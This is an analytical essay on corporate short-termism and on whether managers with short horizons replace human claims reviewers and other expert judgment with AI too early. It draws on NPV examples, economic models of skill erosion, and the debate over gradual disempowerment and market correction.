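# Corporate short-termism and firms' decisions to replace human judgment with AI

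## What short-termism is and what a firm gives up when AI takes over judgment

Corporate short-termism, or managerial myopia, means choosing a smaller gain soon over a larger one later when the firm's owners, if fully informed, would have chosen the later one. The usual examples are dropping research projects and buying back shares with cash the firm could have invested. AI has added another, because firms can now give software a great deal of work that used to need an employee's judgment, such as deciding whether an insurance claim is valid or a loan is safe. The firm saves on wages within the year, while any losses come later. Whether managers with short-term targets will therefore replace people too early and too widely is a question for both corporate finance and AI research, and those who have considered it disagree.

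### What an insurer saves and what it may lose

Insurance claims are a good example of this decision because large insurers are already making it. In January 2026, the chief executive of Travelers, a big US insurer, told analysts that staffing in its claims call centres was down by a third and that four centres would become two (Carrier Management, 2026). By then, more than half of all claims could be processed automatically, and customers chose that option about two-thirds of the time. By June, Travelers had launched a fully autonomous voice assistant for claims nationwide, according to OpenAI (2026), which supplied the technology.

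Taking down the details of a car accident requires little judgment. Suppose a smaller insurer goes further and considers replacing its claims reviewers, who decide whether a doubtful claim falls under the policy, how much to pay and when to send an investigator. Replacement here means having AI make these decisions and either removing the reviewers or no longer giving them enough practice to keep their skills.

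When a firm replaces reviewers with AI, the wages it saves are easy to see, but no comparable figure records what the reviewers knew. At Travelers, savings in the claims organisation lower loss adjustment expense, the cost of handling claims, and so improve the loss ratio, which investors follow every quarter.

Some of what they knew is institutional knowledge, meaning what a firm's staff jointly know about its systems, clients, past decisions and exceptions. A good part of it is tacit knowledge, which people have gained through practice and not written down. For example, a reviewer may sense that a repair estimate is too high long before they can say why. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) divides expertise into two parts. An AI vendor will pick up the first part anyway, because it learns from all its customers. The second part is specific to one firm, and includes knowledge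 of its regulator's habits and the reasons behind decisions made years ago. No vendor can supply this second part, so only the firm's own senior staff can pass it on.

A firm can also lose this knowledge because nobody new acquires it. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that US postings for junior claims adjusters have fallen by close to 50 percent since early 2024, compared with 15 percent for entry-level jobs overall. Senior postings remain around 80 percent above their 2017 level, so insurers evidently still want experienced adjusters, but it is less clear who is training the next ones. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues more generally that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who formed their judgment before AI existed.

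A firm can also lose oversight capacity, its ability to notice, judge and correct its AI systems' mistakes. If the AI starts rejecting valid claims after a change in the wording of a policy, someone has to recognise that the rejections are wrong. Reviewers who have left cannot do that, and those who stayed may be out of practice. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study that sorts possible harms from workplace AI agents, classifies 1,782 scenarios, about a fifth of its collection, as erosion of human capability. In 1,420 of them, workers stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the AI produces. In 97 percent of the erosion scenarios, the AI assists a person who keeps the job. The scenarios are imagined, so they do not measure how often such erosion happens, but they show why the definition of replacement has to cover people who remain on the payroll and merely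 click "approve".

The firm also gives up some of its ability to reverse the decision. If the AI disappoints or its price goes up, the insurer will want its reviewers back, but by then they may have retired or lost their skills. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a population of agents who do a task either by their own skill or with AI. They copy whoever is doing better, gain skill by practice and lose it by relying on AI. In this model, a temporary advantage, such as a period of low AI prices, can leave the population dependent on AI after the advantage has gone. The result does not transfer directly to a firm, because the agents imitate one another and have no employer deciding for them. But the same mechanism would apply in a claims department, where returning to human judgment would become harder the longer the department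 had relied on AI.

How late such losses might arrive depends on assumptions that nobody has yet established. In Catrinescu's baseline simulation of a firm, output does not suffer until 2032, and by 2035 the loss is still only 1.5 percent of the firm's tasks. By then, the firm's capacity for work that the AI does not cover has fallen by about 41 percent, but this decline does not show up in the output figures. Such results depend heavily on how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which Catrinescu calls the least well identified number in the model.

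### The same decision over two years and over six

Suppose that replacing the reviewers saves the insurer 10 million a year in years 1 and 2. In years 3 through 6, overpaid claims, lawsuits and expensive outside experts cost more than the insurer saves in wages, leaving it worse off by 8 million a year, with no further effects after that.

Money that comes later is worth less than money now, if only because money now can earn a return. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later money counts for less. The net present value (NPV) of a decision is the sum of its future gains and losses, each reduced for how far off it is:

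$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $C_t$ is the gain or loss in year $t$ and $r$ is the discount rate. A positive NPV means the decision is worth taking. At 10 percent, the 10 saved in year 1 is worth 10/1.1, or about 9.1, today, and the 8 lost in year 6 is worth 8/1.1⁶, or about 4.5.

| Year | Gain or loss | Value today at 10% | Running total at 10% | Value today at 25% | Running total at 25% |
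|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +9.1 | +9.1 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 2 | +10 | +8.3 | +17.4 | +6.4 | +14.4 |
| 3 | −8 | −6.0 | +11.3 | −4.1 | +10.3 |
| 4 | −8 | −5.5 | +5.9 | −3.3 | +7.0 |
| 5 | −8 | −5.0 | +0.9 | −2.6 | +4.4 |
| 6 | −8 | −4.5 | −3.6 | −2.1 | +2.3 |

Owners who discount at 10 percent lose about 3.6 from the replacement, but the manager who decides may count a gain. A manager's effective horizon is how far ahead results still bring that manager reward or blame, and it may be short because of a yearly bonus, an expected promotion or a planned sale of the company. To a manager with an effective horizon of two years, the replacement is worth +17.4, the total at the end of year 2. Longer horizons can also lead managers to make replacements that hurt owners. Catrinescu's model, which extends one from Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, has a manager who looks three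 years ahead. In the insurer's case, that manager would count +11.3, and one who expects to answer for five full years would still count +0.9.

The right-hand columns show that at a discount rate of 25 percent, the replacement has an NPV of about +2.3 over the six years. The NPV turns positive once the rate exceeds roughly 17.5 percent. If the owners themselves would apply a rate of 25 percent, they want the reviewers replaced, and a manager who replaces them is serving the owners well.

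The test for short-termism is therefore whether a decision is bad for the owners at their own discount rate, counting all the years it affects. The standard academic definition contains the same condition. Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, in *Corporate Short-Termism*, define short-termism as a managerial preference for the short term that undermines the firm's long-term interests. Some writing on AI uses the word more loosely. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), which describes large-scale AI labour substitution as institutional short-termism, applies the word to any pattern of putting immediate, measurable gains before slower and more durable value. By that standard, the owners at 25 percent are also short-termist. The stricter test is more useful because it identifies who is harmed and therefore who has a motive to stop the decision.

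### Bad or hasty replacements that are not short-termism

Outsiders can see only that the reviewers are gone. At least three explanations other than short-termism fit that observation, and each calls for a different remedy.

The owners may have good reason to be impatient. An insurer that is about to run out of cash is right to take 10 now and deal with year 3 if it survives. Shareholders of a heavily indebted firm may also rationally prefer early money, because part of any distant gain goes to the lenders. *Optimal Short-Termism*, a finance paper that models this effect, finds that a short-term bias in managers can then benefit shareholders at the bondholders' expense. Short-termism in such a firm can therefore be good for the owners but bad for the firm as a whole.

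The manager may also simply be wrong about AI. Suppose a manager discounts at 10 percent and considers all six years, but expects the later losses to be 5 a year when they will really be 8. The forecast NPV is about +4.3, so replacement looks sensible, as it would with any forecast loss below about 6.6 a year. This mistake is easy to make, and when AI is improving as quickly as it has in 2026, the forecast may turn out to be right, since a later system could do well what the current one does badly. *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) describes insurers whose job cuts are intensifying while it remains unclear whether the technology is delivering what they expected. Either over-optimism or short-termism could explain this, and the two probably occur together, because a manager who will have moved on by year 3 has little reason to study year 3 carefully. Better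 forecasts would correct an honest error but would not change the incentive the bonus creates.

The last possibility is that the loss falls on somebody else. Suppose the true damage is 8 a year, but 3 of it falls on policyholders who never appeal when the AI rejects their valid claims. The insurer bears only 5, so its NPV is again +4.3, even with a perfect forecast and a full horizon. Economists call a cost that a firm imposes on others an externality. The Harvard law professor Mark Roe, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), argues that such cases should not be called short-termism. A company that poisons groundwater year after year is following a long-term strategy, and more patient shareholders would not stop the pollution. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jobs. In its model, each firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears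 only a fraction of the demand that disappears when workers lose their income, so all firms automate too much even if they foresee the result.

### Why the question matters for AI safety

Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them intend. Alignment in this sense doesn't protect against managers who intend to hand over too much. An insurer's AI could be perfectly aligned and still replace the reviewers, because that is what the manager intended.

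Kulveit, Douglas and co-authors (2025) extend this worry to society as a whole in their gradual disempowerment argument. They hold that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many ordinary decisions to rely on AI, without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. The economic part of the argument concerns firms. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI first replaces labour and then takes over the human roles in economic decision-making, until people are irrelevant to both. Competition pushes firms in this direction, because a firm that insists on human judgment where AI is cheaper and faster risks losing business to one that does not.

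Competition could push far-sighted firms to hand judgment over to AI, so short-termism is not needed to explain why firms do it. But short-termism would lead firms to hand over more judgment than is good even for their own shareholders, and they might do so without any competitors.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that the process gets very far if AI is aligned. The leaders of states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of problems, and problems that build up slowly leave time to respond. Davidson also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since an aligned AI might decide better than people do. The NPV test supports this last point, because if the AI reviews claims better and keeps doing so, the firm loses nothing in years 3 to 6.

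The truthful adviser is a harder case. It would help a manager whose forecast is wrong, but not the manager in the example, who can know all about years 3 to 6 and still be 17.4 ahead. But the owners could ask the same AI the same question, and short-termism depends a good deal on owners not knowing what their managers know, so Davidson's point holds in a weaker form. In the discussion under the post, one of the paper's authors replied that this picture of a few people in control is wrong for large corporations as well as for states, because the person nominally in charge is often more the organisation's servant than its master. Fixing problems when they emerge works only while there is still somebody who can do the reviewing. Jedlička separately objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance. Allianz Partners, an insurance and assistance company, negotiated with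 its works councils for six months before it announced up to 1,800 job cuts in July 2026, citing AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026).

There are four main views of how firms will behave. The first is that short horizons will lead them to hand too much judgment to AI. The second is that markets and competition will correct this mistake, and Roe (2022) maintains that the common charge of corporate short-termism itself lacks evidence. The third is that short horizons either hold back the use of AI, because using it well takes investment that pays off late, or steer firms towards cheap substitution. The fourth is that short horizons are not the cause, and even fully far-sighted firms would do much the same. These views differ on whether managers sacrifice long-term value to meet targets, whether anyone can see the losses in time, how large and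 reversible those losses are, and whether more patient owners or stronger employees would choose differently.

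## The view that short horizons will make firms hand over too much

The argument that firms will replace too many people with AI rests on two claims. The first is that managers of listed companies have reason to raise this year's profit even when this hurts the owners. The second is that AI makes this easy, because the skills a firm stops using take years to disappear. Economists developed the first claim in the 1980s, without reference to AI.

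### Why managers inflate earnings that investors already distrust

In the model in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989), managers inflate current profits at the expense of the firm's future even though investors are never fooled on average. This result countered an argument that many economists then used to dismiss managers' complaints about pressure from the stock market. They argued that rational investors would see through inflated profits, so inflating them could only hurt the share price.

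A firm's natural earnings, what it would earn without manipulation, have a lasting part and a random part. Investors cannot observe the two separately, so they use each year's reported earnings to estimate what the firm will earn later. The manager can raise this year's figure by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by dropping a project that would have earned more than the discount rate. The implicit interest rate rises as the manager borrows more, because the least valuable projects are dropped first. Investors cannot see how much of the profit comes from borrowing. The manager cares about today's share price as well as the long run. In the model, this is because the manager will soon sell some shares, but a takeover threat or a need to issue new stock would have the same effect.

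Suppose an insurer would earn 100 million a year if its manager didn't shift profit between years. Each year, the manager brings forward 5 million from the next year, which reduces the next year's profit by 6 million. Reported profit is then 99 million a year, which is 100 million plus the 5 million brought forward minus the 6 million lost to the previous year's shift. Investors know about the practice, so they add back 1 million and correctly estimate underlying earnings at 100 million. The owners still lose 1 million a year, even though investors are not deceived.

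Now suppose the manager stops borrowing. This year's profit is 94, because the firm still has to repay last year's 6. Investors cannot see that the borrowing has stopped, so they add back 1 as usual and conclude that natural earnings have fallen to 95. If they treat a fifth of such a drop as lasting, they expect earnings to be 1 million lower every year from now on, which reduces the firm's value by 10 million at a discount rate of 10 percent.

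In a simple case, the manager owns the whole firm and plans to sell 5 percent of it at the new price. Stopping the borrowing would cost the manager 5 million in profit now and 0.5 million on the sale. In return, the manager would get 95 percent of the 6 million saved next year, worth about 5.2 million today. The manager would end up about 0.3 million worse off, and so keeps borrowing. A manager who sold nothing would gain about 0.5 million by stopping.

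It would be better if managers did not inflate profits and investors did not expect them to. But that arrangement could not last, because a manager whom investors trusted could raise the share price by inflating. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, the manager borrows until one more unit of profit this year costs the firm

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi\lambda}{r}\right)$$

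units next year. Here $b$ is the amount borrowed, $c(b)$ what it costs the following year, $r$ the discount rate, $\pi$ the share of the holding that the manager sells, and $\lambda$ the weight investors put on this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. If $\pi$ is zero, the cost is $1+r$, which is what the owners want. With the insurer's numbers ($r$ = 0.10, $\pi$ = 0.05, $\lambda$ = 0.2), it is about 1.27. The manager therefore gives up projects that return anything up to 27 percent, although the owners would be happy with 10.

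Replacing the claims reviewers is a loan of this kind. Its implicit interest rate is about 17.5 percent, the rate at which the replacement's NPV is zero. Owners who discount at 10 percent should refuse the loan, but a manager with a hurdle rate of 27 percent would take it. The comparison is rough because Stein's loans last only one year.

The strength of the pressure depends a good deal on $\lambda$. Investors learn little from a start-up's current earnings, and with $\lambda$ at zero the hurdle rate drops to about 16 percent. For a mature firm whose earnings are a good guide to its future, with $\lambda$ at 0.8, the rate would be about 62 percent. If Stein is right, established insurers and banks should be more tempted than young companies to cut too deeply.

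The model depends on investors not seeing the sacrifice. A cancelled factory is easy to see, so Stein expects managers to cut less visible investments first, such as extra staff time for clients, which accountants book as an ordinary operating cost. Accountants book an experienced reviewer's salary the same way, even if it partly pays for the firm's future ability to judge claims. Investors do see job cuts, and Travelers told analysts about its own, but they find it much harder to see whether a firm has cut idle staff or people it will need in three years.

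Stein gives a suggestive case. In the early 1980s, Analog Devices, a US semiconductor maker, financed small technology firms whose losses did not normally appear in its income statement. A 1985 change in accounting standards made those losses count against its reported profit. Its investment in such firms fell from 9.7 million dollars in 1984 to 4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This is only one company, and it may have had other reasons for cutting back.

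Sceptics of corporate short-termism pointed out that share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments, which suggests that investors do not punish spending on the future. Stein replies that prices would rise even if managers were badly short-termist, because if they approve only projects that return 27 percent or more, each announcement is very good news. The reply works, but it also shows how hard the theory is to test, particularly since the investments it predicts managers will cut are the ones that accounts record least well.

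Better-informed investors would not necessarily help. *The short-termism trap* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) sets out a theory in which firms compete for informed investors with short horizons by choosing projects that pay early. Because the firms only draw these investors away from one another, they all end up giving up valuable long-term projects for marginal short-term gains.

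### How AI use trades skill for output

Stein's manager needs something to run down for short-term gain, and in Caosun and Aral's model it is the skill of the people who work with AI. The equations and examples that follow come from the April 2026 version of their paper, which Catrinescu notes they have since revised.

A decision-maker chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, from $u = 0$ (not at all) to $u = 1$ (for everything). If the worker's skill is $S$, output at that moment is

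$$p = (1-u)\,S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

The first term is the work the person still does alone, so output equals skill when no AI is used. The second term is what AI adds. In it, $\alpha$ is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and $\beta$ measures how much the AI's contribution grows with the user's judgment. $\gamma$ lowers the return as use increases, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

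Drafting reports from a template has a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$, since a senior partner gets little more out of the AI than a first-year associate does. Client strategy has a low $\alpha$ and a high $\beta$. The same AI can also have a different $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in different workflows. If a reviewer just approves the AI's decisions, $\beta$ is low because the reviewer adds little judgment. If the reviewer has to form a view of the claim before seeing the AI's answer, $\beta$ is higher, though the process is slower.

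Skill changes over time according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\left[\bar S\,(1-u) - S\right]$$

where $\bar S$ is the worker's full potential and $\kappa$ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill moves towards $\bar S(1-u)$, so someone who uses AI half the time eventually keeps half of their potential. At $\kappa$ = 0.3, half of the adjustment takes about 2.3 years.

The decision-maker knows all this and maximises total future output, discounted at a rate $\delta$. Even so, the best choice may leave output permanently lower than it would have been without AI, because the gains come first and so count for more. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. A deployment falls into one of five regions, depending on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

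| Region | Best choice for the decision-maker | Long-run output compared with no AI | Caosun and Aral's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No AI | Same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Partial use | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| III | Full automation | Lower | Customer service scripting |
| IV | Partial use | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | Full automation | Higher | Data entry, templated letters |

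The examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for these jobs. Caosun and Aral did check the $\beta$ channel against existing experiments, using a rating of how much judgment each occupation requires. Among the seven experiments with enough data, the rating separated the three in which AI mostly helped weaker workers from the two in which it mostly helped stronger ones. This supports the distinction between the channels but does not test the model's assumption that skill erodes over the years.

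### What a shorter horizon changes

In Proposition 5, Caosun and Aral compare two decision-makers with different discount rates. The one with the higher rate chooses more AI use at every level of skill, and the worker ends up with less skill. A higher rate also widens the range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that leads to steady-state loss. They prove this for cases in which both would choose partial use.

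A manager with a short horizon gives less weight to the skill that AI use destroys, because skill pays off later. In the simplest case, $\beta = 1$, AI adds the same amount whatever the worker's skill, and a unit of skill is worth $1/(\delta+\kappa)$, where $\delta$ is the discount rate. With $\kappa = 0.3$, that is 2.5 at a discount rate of 10 percent but about 1.6 at 33 percent, the rate Caosun and Aral assign to a manager with an effective tenure of three years.

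In this case, the best level of use is

$$u^* = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left(\alpha - \frac{\kappa \bar S}{\delta+\kappa}\right)$$

and the decision-maker adopts AI only if $\alpha$ is above the threshold $\kappa \bar S/(\delta+\kappa)$. Take $\gamma$ = 1, $\bar S$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.7. At 10 percent, the threshold is 0.75, so a patient decision-maker does not adopt. At 33 percent, it is about 0.476, so the impatient one does and sets $u$ at about 0.11. Skill and output then develop as follows:

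| Time since adoption | Skill compared with no AI | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +6.6% |
| 1 year | −2.9% | +3.7% |
| 2 years | −5.0% | +1.5% |
| 3 years | −6.6% | −0.1% |
| 5 years | −8.7% | −2.1% |
| 10 years | −10.6% | −4.1% |
| Long run | −11.2% | −4.6% |

Output stays above its old level for almost exactly three years. At a discount rate of 33 percent, adopting AI is worth about 1.3 percent more than doing without it, while at 10 percent it is worth about 1.8 percent less. Stein's manager would also adopt, since a discount rate of 27 percent gives a threshold of about 0.53.

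If the worker is the one who discounts at 10 percent, Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. Someone else has chosen how much AI the worker uses, and over a lifetime the worker is worse off than with no AI at all. In the model, workers who choose for themselves can't fall into the trap, because they could always have chosen to use no AI.

The trap occurs over a narrower range of values than readers may infer from Proposition 5. With the other values unchanged, the manager's choice leaves the patient party worse off than without AI only when $\alpha$ is between about 0.48 and 1.02. Above that range, the manager still uses more AI than the patient party would like, but both are better off than without AI.

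In Caosun and Aral's own example, which is of this milder kind, the manager wastes most of the AI's benefit but does not create a trap. The example has $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 1.3, so skilled workers get more out of the AI. A manager with a three-year tenure sets long-run use at 0.26, whereas a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential instead of 0.86. These figures assume $\gamma$ = 1. Under the manager's policy, someone who discounts at 10 percent then gains about 0.7 percent over having no AI, compared with about 2.5 percent under the policy they would choose themselves.

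The consequences can be worse where AI helps novices much more than experts. Unskilled workers then use AI heavily, lose what skill they have and rely on it even more, while experts practise and keep improving. Caosun and Aral derive conditions under which having a slightly more impatient manager is enough to make a worker lose skill instead of improving. A firm's juniors would then not become the experts it expected.

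If short horizons cause the overuse, lengthening them should reduce it. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how their staff's skills develop in later years. They also propose an experiment in which a firm randomly assigns managers to short-term bonuses or multi-year targets. The managers on short-term bonuses should adopt more AI and their staff should lose more skill, but only in deployments close to steady-state loss. Where AI clearly improves long-run output, the bonus period should make no difference. This result would be much better evidence that short horizons cause overuse than a count of job cuts.

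### Whether long-term shareholders lose as well

The augmentation trap concerns the worker's welfare, while short-termism is defined by harm to the owners. Caosun and Aral mention that managers can be misaligned with long-run shareholders in the same way, but they work out only the case of manager and worker. Much of their argument also applies to owners. Proposition 5 depends only on the two discount rates, so it also holds for an owner whose return rises and falls with output. In the worked example, an owner who discounts at 10 percent would lose the same 1.8 percent.

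Other parts of the model do not carry over. It also covers workers who value their skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to find another job, and these workers can fall into the trap even when the manager is perfectly patient. That loss is an externality to the owners. Shareholders can also recover in ways that workers cannot. If one reviewer's judgment fades, the firm may be able to hire another whose judgment is intact. Hiring does not help if competitors have let their reviewers' skills fade too, or if the lost knowledge is specific to the firm.

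A more basic difficulty is that the model contains no dismissals. One worker stays with one firm and uses more or less AI, which fits reviewers who keep their jobs but lose practice. A firm that dismisses its reviewers loses their skill at once and can't recover it by cutting back on AI. The model also leaves out wages, although saving them is usually the reason for replacing reviewers. Including wages would make replacement more tempting to managers and more often right for owners, so it is unclear whether the net mistake would be larger or smaller. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) notes that the model deals mainly with skill erosion in workers who use AI, and adds a firm that decides how much labour to hold in reserve as it adopts AI.

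A patient owner may also accept a decline in output. If $\alpha$ is 1 in the worked example, an owner who discounts at 10 percent will choose some AI use even though output ends up 1.6 percent lower, because the early gains are worth more than the later losses. Falling skill and output at a firm that uses AI are therefore not enough to show that its managers were short-termist.

The most important assumption in 2026 may be that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never change. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that better AI tends to raise $\alpha$ and can move a firm into the region where full automation pays, in which case an early adopter might never experience the loss. But they expect $\beta$ to fall as workers get used to the AI and stop questioning it, which would move some good deployments into steady-state loss.

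Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, use a two-period model in which the AI can improve and workers can change employers. A firm keeps workers involved partly so that they can take over when the AI fails. A more reliable AI reduces this need, but workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so a firm may do most to maintain skill when the AI is moderately reliable. When workers can leave, the firm cannot keep the full return on the skill it builds, so it invests less if workers pay little attention to how a job will develop them. If they pay close attention, firms may instead keep them involved to attract them. Competition for workers can therefore offset some of the overuse of AI. This is most plausible for skilled people near the level of the AI, because Singh and colleagues find that firms have most reason to attract them.

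Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always slows learning. That is clearly too strong, since people can also learn from AI, but the conclusion may not depend on this assumption. *The AI Skill Trap*, another model of AI use and learning, includes a version in which moderate use speeds up learning. In that version, workers still split into a skilled and an unskilled group in the long run, as long as full delegation slows learning.

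### How visible output can hide the loss

A patient owner might still stop this by noticing the decline in time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* gives a reason to doubt that owners will notice, which it calls capability masking. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work. They then hire less and rely more on outside AI providers. The remaining staff spend more time checking, undocumented knowledge disappears, and fewer juniors learn the job. When this happens across many firms, the economy has fewer people who can repair things when they go wrong.

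The paper calls this result capability debt. The firm maintains its visible output by running down the skill, review capacity and training it will need later. It may find out how valuable a reviewer's judgment was only when something unusual happens.

Caosun and Aral's model supports part of this argument. In every case in the model where a firm adopts AI, output rises at first, so the firm cannot tell from early productivity figures whether the deployment will pay off. Caosun and Aral recommend testing workers without AI from time to time. But in their worked example, output starts to fall right after the first day, so a firm that tracked it carefully would notice the decline within a year or two, unless better AI or some other change was raising output at the same time. AI is improving so fast that this may well be happening in many firms.

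*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*'s best evidence that people misjudge what AI does for them is a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the misjudgment is still relevant. However, the programmers' misjudgment was about speed, and the trial did not examine whether they lost skill. Researchers have measured skill loss in other settings.

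The paper is, by its own description, a conceptual synthesis, and it does not test whether firms that replace people with AI go through these steps. Managers who are themselves misled by the AI's output have also made an honest forecasting error. Masking supports the charge of short-termism only when managers suspect the loss and owners cannot see it, as in Stein's model.

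## The view that markets and competition correct the mistake

Critics have accused American managers of short-sightedness for more than forty years, and sceptics think the damage would be visible by now if the critics were right. Sceptics can accept that some managers cut too deeply to meet a target, but they doubt that this is common or lasting, because investors can pay more for shares in firms that plan for the long term and customers can leave those that don't.

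### Forty years of warnings

The economist Steven Kaplan makes the simplest version of the case in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?* (2018). If firms had been sacrificing their future for so long, he argues, their profitability would have eroded by now, and it has not. In a shorter version of the argument for Chicago Booth, Kaplan cites an influential article from the early 1980s in which Robert Hayes and William Abernathy of Harvard accused American companies of serving existing markets when they should have been creating new ones. Profits rose over the next three decades. The complaint is too old for critics to reply that firms have become short-termist only recently.

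Kaplan also points to the high prices investors pay for firms whose earnings are far in the future. *Short Termism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about start-ups that have very high valuations but no revenue. Investors who ignored distant profits would pay nothing for these start-ups. The post accepts that share prices may be wrong, but finds no convincing evidence that the errors favour the short run. Also, if listed firms kept turning down good long-term projects, someone could profit by buying the firms and approving the projects. Whether private owners actually invest more has to be tested by direct comparison.

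Some short-term planning is sensible because a firm has little reason to plan far beyond the life of its assets. The economist Tyler Cowen notes in *Is corporate thinking too short-term?* (2016) that the average corporate asset lasts about six years in information technology, 11 in health care and 12 to 15 in consumer products.

Kaplan's evidence is strong against the claim that short-termism does damage that builds up over decades, but much weaker against the claim that it causes a steady loss. In the example based on Stein's model, the insurer earns 99 million every year when it could earn 100 million, so its profits never decline. If every firm in the country behaved this way, total profits would grow as fast as before from a slightly lower base, and Kaplan's test would not detect the loss. High profits can also have other causes, such as weak competition.

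### Research spending and other causes

In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*, Roe (2022) examines whether short-termism harms the economy as a whole. Roe reports that corporate spending on research and development is growing faster than the economy, despite the common charge that impatient shareholders make companies cut research. That leaves only the question of whether the spending is growing fast enough. Government support for research, however, has fallen, and in *Missing the Target*, the book that includes this chapter, Roe would begin by reversing that decline.

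Investment in buildings and equipment has weakened in the United States, but *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture*, a summary of Roe's argument, notes that it has fallen more sharply in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many of these countries have weaker stock markets and fewer activist shareholders. If stock market pressure were the main cause of the decline, investment should have fallen more in the United States.

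Roe also argues that people still believe the charge because they are unhappy about fast technological change and insecure work, and blame the stock market. The same could easily happen with AI, since anyone who dislikes AI layoffs has a reason to call them short-sighted, whether or not shareholders lose by them. Wrongly blaming short-termism then leads to weak remedies. In an interview with Project Syndicate, Roe says that making companies pay for their emissions would do far more for the climate than any change to their time horizons. By the same logic, if an insurer's AI rejects valid claims and most policyholders never appeal, a penalty for each wrongful rejection would influence both patient and impatient managers.

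The comparison between countries is the best part of this case. The research figures are weaker evidence, because companies report research spending as a separate item, and Stein expected managers to start by cutting what investors cannot see. An insurer could increase its research budget while letting its reviewers fall out of practice. Roe also focuses on the stock market, but a yearly bonus can shorten a manager's horizon even in a company with no listed shares.

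### What investors and customers can see

The AI boom is evidence that investors can wait for returns. Meta has committed US$600 billion to building data centres and recruiting AI researchers, according to the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026). A shareholder who cared only about the next quarter would object to spending on that scale, because much of the return, if it comes, is years away.

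However, shareholders who are patient about AI can still be impatient about staff. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Meta was planning to lay off as much as 20 percent of its workforce. The University of Sydney article distinguishes layoffs that AI makes possible, because fewer people can do the same work, from layoffs that pay for AI, and puts Meta's in the second group. In an analysis, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ expects job cuts to become the default response as investors demand a return on the billions already spent. Shareholders can see a data centre, and executives can tell them how it will produce growth. Nobody presents the judgment of experienced claims reviewers to them in that way, so a high share price for Meta is poor evidence that shareholders would wait for the benefits of keeping such people.

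Competition could correct the mistake even if investors did not. Suppose a rival of the insurer keeps its reviewers. From year 3, the first insurer loses 8 million a year and must raise its premiums or accept lower profits, while the rival can win its customers. Some firms that replaced people with AI, Ford among them, have already reversed the decision. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects companies to undo half of their AI layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower wages.

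How quickly competition works depends on what customers notice. They notice a bad chatbot at once. But a driver who makes one claim in ten years can hardly compare the judgment of two insurers, and a driver has no reason to complain when the AI approves an inflated repair bill. Customers pay for overpaid claims only later, when premiums go up. In years 1 and 2, competition even favours the insurer that replaced its reviewers, because it has an extra 10 million a year to undercut a rival that kept them. The rival has to survive those two years before it gains anything, and the manager who made the mistake may have left by then.

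### How share prices react to AI layoffs

If announcing AI layoffs reliably raised the share price, managers would have an obvious reason to overdo them. Economists usually test for this effect with an event study. They compare a company's share return in the days around an announcement (the event window) with the return they would have expected given the overall market's movement.

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed US companies over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). The average share-price return on the layoff announcements was close to zero. Shares in some companies jumped, including those of the payments firm Block, but in more than half of the cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Ma does not give the number of layoff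 announcements or the event window, so it is hard to judge how precise the average is.

Goldman Sachs found a worse reaction when its analysts linked recent layoff announcements to earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave harmless reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Fortune (2025) reported that these companies' shares fell by 2 percent on average. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes this as a 2 percent shortfall against the market and a change from earlier periods, when investors often rewarded such news. The companies also had faster growth in capital spending and debt, and weaker profit growth, so investors may have suspected that the harmless reason hid a real problem.

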